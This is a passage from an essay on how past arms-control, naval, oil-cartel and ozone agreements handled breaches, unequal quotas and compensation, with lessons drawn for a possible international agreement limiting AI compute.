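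A narrower agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, followed within two years, in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Both sides remained free to test underground. The renewed testing was not the only reason for the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime.

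American policy under the treaty was to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Foster judged in 1985 that the underground programme maintained only a small fraction of the capability needed to do this, yet neither superpower had resumed atmospheric testing. France and China, which never joined the treaty, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the superpowers did not follow them. Both superpowers could still develop new weapons underground, so the treaty required little of them and was what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call a shallow agreement.

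### The naval treaties

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap almost 1.9 million tons of ships, including many still under construction. The United States, which had the largest building programme, offered to scrap the most, 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan.

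The conference produced a treaty in February 1922 that set quotas for battleships and battlecruisers and, with a few exceptions, stopped the powers from building new ones for ten years. A second treaty, negotiated in London in 1930, extended the halt to 1936 and set quotas for smaller ships.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 (ships) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 |
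| Britain | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | Did not accept a quota |
| Italy | 175,000 | Did not accept a quota |

Japan had asked to be allowed 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners thought 70% would be enough, and 60% too little, to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60%, so it was useless for Japan to hold out for more. In return, the United States and Britain promised to build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without strong bases there, their fleets would have been much less of a threat to Japan.

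Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a limit of 60% of American capital ship tonnage in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty because he expected a race against the much richer United States to leave Japan with even less. A Chinese government could apply the same reasoning to a compute freeze if it expected Nvidia to keep growing faster than Huawei.

The first treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. The London treaty closed that gap and gave Japan better terms in some classes, with 70% of the American tonnage in destroyers and equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which kept Japan close to 70% in that class for several years. Under an "escalator clause", a signatory that felt threatened by a non-member's shipbuilding could exceed its quota after giving notice, and the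 others could then build in proportion. An AI agreement could use a similar clause if a third country started to catch up.

None of this satisfied the treaty's opponents in Tokyo. The naval general staff accused the government of overriding it, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the next year. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, officers hostile to the treaties took control of the navy. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934. It demanded equality at new talks in London and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. The limits on its fleet lapsed at the end of that year.

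The American threat to outbuild Japan had not looked very serious, because the United States had stayed below its treaty limits for years and Congress authorised a navy of full treaty size only in March 1934. After the limits lapsed, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at around 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum for a single ship. Congress approved a 20% larger navy in 1938 and a further increase of about 70% in 1940. This response was overwhelming, but the ships would take years to build. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet would fall from 70% of American strength that year to about 30% by 1944. Japan went to war before the new ships arrived, and the expected decline gave it a reason to do so.

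It is hard to say how much the ratio contributed to the collapse. Japanese officers resented it, but Japan kept to roughly the same ratio for almost 15 years, under governments that wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. The depression, the war in China and the military's growing power at home changed what Japan's leaders wanted, and a somewhat better quota would probably not have kept Japan in the treaties. Aircraft had also made battleships less important, so by the late 1930s the treaties' main quotas no longer limited the ships that mattered most.

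### Oil quotas and two price wars

The members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, agree to produce less oil than they could to keep the price up. Each would earn more by exceeding its quota while the others kept to theirs. In March 1983 they set a joint ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and gave every member except Saudi Arabia a quota. Saudi Arabia was to adjust its output as needed to support the price.

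Several other members took advantage of this by exceeding their quotas or selling at secret discounts, and Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, was bearing nearly the whole cost of restraint. It warned the others to stop, then in the autumn began selling on terms that guaranteed refiners a profit, and by the following summer its output had more than doubled. The price of oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10.

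In December 1986 the members agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18 a barrel. Saudi Arabia now had a quota like everyone else and no longer had to cut its output when other members overproduced, so the price war had corrected the unequal burden. But the kingdom earned less from oil in 1986 than in 1985, despite selling far more of it, and members soon began cheating on the new quotas.

Cheating explains only part of the crisis. World oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, as high prices encouraged people to save energy and burn other fuels, while producers outside OPEC, notably in the North Sea and Mexico, pumped more. Defending the old price would have required ever deeper cuts even if no member had cheated. Saudi Arabia was competing with outside producers for customers as well as punishing its partners.

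The oil price war of 2020 began with a refusal to cut output further, not with overproduction. Saudi Arabia had been coordinating output with Russia and other non-OPEC producers since late 2016. On March 6, as the pandemic spread, Russia rejected a deeper joint cut. Within days, Saudi Arabia offered large discounts, and it raised its output from just under 10 million barrels a day to about 12 million in April. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell from about $50 to below $20.

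On April 12 Saudi Arabia, Russia and their partners agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest cut oil producers had ever negotiated. Saudi Arabia and Russia each accepted a production quota of 8.5 million. Five weeks of competition had apparently changed Russia's mind, but demand had also fallen by around a fifth and storage tanks were filling up, so producers would have had to shut down wells anyway. Trump was also pressing both governments to settle, because American oil companies were losing money. When Mexico offered to cut only 100,000 of the 400,000 barrels a day asked of it, he promised that American reductions would cover most of the rest.

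Saudi Arabia could carry out its threat because it had idle wells and some of the lowest production costs in the world. A state that kept its surplus chips idle but in working order would have a similar reserve. But a price war is unusually easy to call off, because oil left in the ground is still there when the war ends and producers can return to their earlier output within weeks.

### The Montreal Protocol

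In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The original terms required cuts of 50% by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, so at first they had the most to replace. Developing countries stood to lose future growth, since they expected millions of people to buy their first refrigerators. India and China declined to sign until somebody paid for the more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays only the extra cost of switching.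 In its later agreements, it released the money in instalments after auditors confirmed each reduction. The low-cost state in the two-state model must also be paid only after its reductions are confirmed.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that did not join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later extended the ban to goods that contained them. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol covers.

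Members enforced this agreement without threatening to resume making CFCs themselves. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected and closed illegal plants, and emissions fell back within about a year. The roughly six-year delay in detection gave China no advantage over other states.

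The availability of substitutes may explain the Montreal Protocol's success better than the treaty's design. By the late 1980s chemical companies knew they could sell replacements for CFCs at a modest extra cost, and DuPont, the largest American producer, came to support controls. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from reduced skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the cost, so the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. With payoffs like these, rich states were not in a prisoner's dilemma. The fund and the trade ban were needed mainly for countries that gained less from cutting CFCs.

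### The end of New START

New START, which took effect on February 5, 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) explains that the limit on total launchers was meant to prevent a breakout, in which a state would use spare launchers to quickly exceed the other two limits. A compute agreement would need to limit idle chips for the same reason.

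Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. The United States responded proportionately, withholding its own data but not abandoning the treaty's numerical limits. The State Department judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but the United States did not deploy more warheads in response.

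In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Eisenhower made much the same conditional promise about nuclear tests in 1958.

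Both countries could quickly add warheads to their deployed forces. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many each could add.

| Force | Warheads the United States could add | Warheads Russia could add | Time for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 in practice | 200 to 300 | Many months |
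| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Much longer, with some silos taking years |

Some of the treaty's cuts are reversible. The US Navy sealed four launch tubes on each missile submarine, and the Air Force converted dozens of B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russian officials complained for years that both changes would be easy to undo, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean For America's Stockpile* (2026).

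So far neither side appears to have used this freedom on a large scale, although the United States has prepared to. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening the submarine tubes. In March 2026 the Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Two re-entry vehicles featured in latest Minuteman III test, AFGSC says* (2026). The Minuteman IIIs on duty carry one warhead each. TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry Now An Open Question* reports that the head of US Strategic Command left open whether they would carry more. TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the administration was weighing both steps.

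Ten months of apparent restraint is weak evidence that the reversion threat works. The two countries no longer exchange figures, and the last ones they shared, 659 American launchers and 540 Russian, date from September 2022. Both had also planned their forces around the treaty's limits, and loading extra warheads would take people and money away from an American modernisation programme that is already behind schedule. On the other hand, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington began a race, which is the kind of reasoning a reversion threat is meant to prompt.

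Defence24's *A race run in the shadows* (2026) reports that the United States spent $69.2 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025 and Russia $9.5 billion. Equal limits therefore protected Russia from an arms race with a competitor that had far more money. American critics thought the limits disadvantaged their own side more, because the treaty left out Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons and China's entire nuclear arsenal.

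The main rival explanation for New START's end is China's nuclear buildup. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile to grow from about 600 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that Russia had violated the terms for years and that the United States could soon face two nuclear equals. On this view, the growing arsenal of a state outside the treaty contributed to its end as much as Russia's conduct did. China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

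On November 19 Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no timetable, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no plans for arms-control talks. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that each leader pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others do. He puts China at about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo, so nobody would have to remove anything, which makes the pledge extremely shallow. The three could count each other's forces by satellite. Lewis wants the pledge to give them time to talk before they commit to larger forces.

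### Reversion, quotas and payments

In 1961, 1985 and 2020, the threat of renewed competition did not stop a state from breaking ranks, and the other side carried out the threat. The parties then reached new terms, within two years for nuclear tests, about a year for oil in the 1980s and five weeks in 2020. Returning to competition looks more useful for renegotiating an agreement than for preventing its breakdown, but partly because breaches that governments considered and decided against rarely leave a record. The threat may have deterred many unrecorded breaches between 1958 and 1961.

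The unequal terms that lasted best were temporary. Developing countries had 14 more years than rich ones to give up CFCs, but both groups had to reach zero. Japan's ratio had no schedule for narrowing, and Saudi Arabia's duty to absorb other members' overproduction had no limit. This supports a compute ratio that narrows on fixed dates, though one success, in a case where cheap substitutes were available, is weak evidence.

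Compensation worked under the Montreal Protocol partly because the losses to be compensated were small. The Multilateral Fund has spent a few billion dollars in more than thirty years, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies now earn in a single year. A smaller model is also a much poorer substitute for a frontier model than a new refrigerant is for CFCs. The Pacific bases may be a closer precedent for the United States and China, because the leading powers there offered security rather than money as compensation.

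### Where AI differs

Speed is the easiest of the three main differences to measure. The table shows how long states took to respond when a party broke or left an agreement.

| Event | First response | Response on a similar scale |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests, September 1961 | Two weeks, with a small underground test | Nearly eight months, with tests in the atmosphere |
| Japan's notice of withdrawal, December 1934 | Nearly three years, when work began on a new American battleship | More than six years, when that ship entered service |
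| Russia's refusal to cut oil output, March 2020 | Days, with price discounts | About four weeks, with higher output |

The United States let its test sites decay while the Soviet Union prepared to test, so it was slow to resume atmospheric testing. The delay was longer than a pause could withstand in Gan's main example. Under an AI agreement, the chips might be running again within days, but a company whose best researchers had left or moved to other work would take longer to restart. States might therefore want to agree on what each may keep ready, although the preparations that let a state respond to a breach would also help it commit one.

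AI is harder to monitor than most of these activities were. Atmospheric tests spread fallout across borders, battleships took years to build, and satellites can count missile silos. Training runs are most like underground nuclear tests, because the largest are conspicuous and the smallest look like harmless activity. In 1963 the test-ban negotiators gave up on inspections and banned only the tests they could detect from outside. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on training compute so high that only an enormous data centre could exceed it, which would leave much dangerous research unrestricted.

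None of the breaches in these cases gave one side a decisive lead. The Soviet Union finished its 45 tests before the United States could respond with its own, but the United States still had a much larger arsenal. Overproducing oil states made money at Saudi Arabia's expense, but they could not stop it from pumping more. Late responses were therefore good enough, and governments could forgive small violations or wait until they were sure of a breach. The Japanese case is a worrying partial exception, because Japan started a war partly to use a temporary advantage that was about to disappear. If secret AI development could turn a lead of a few months into lasting control, states would have to catch a breach before it succeeded, and none of these agreements shows that they could.
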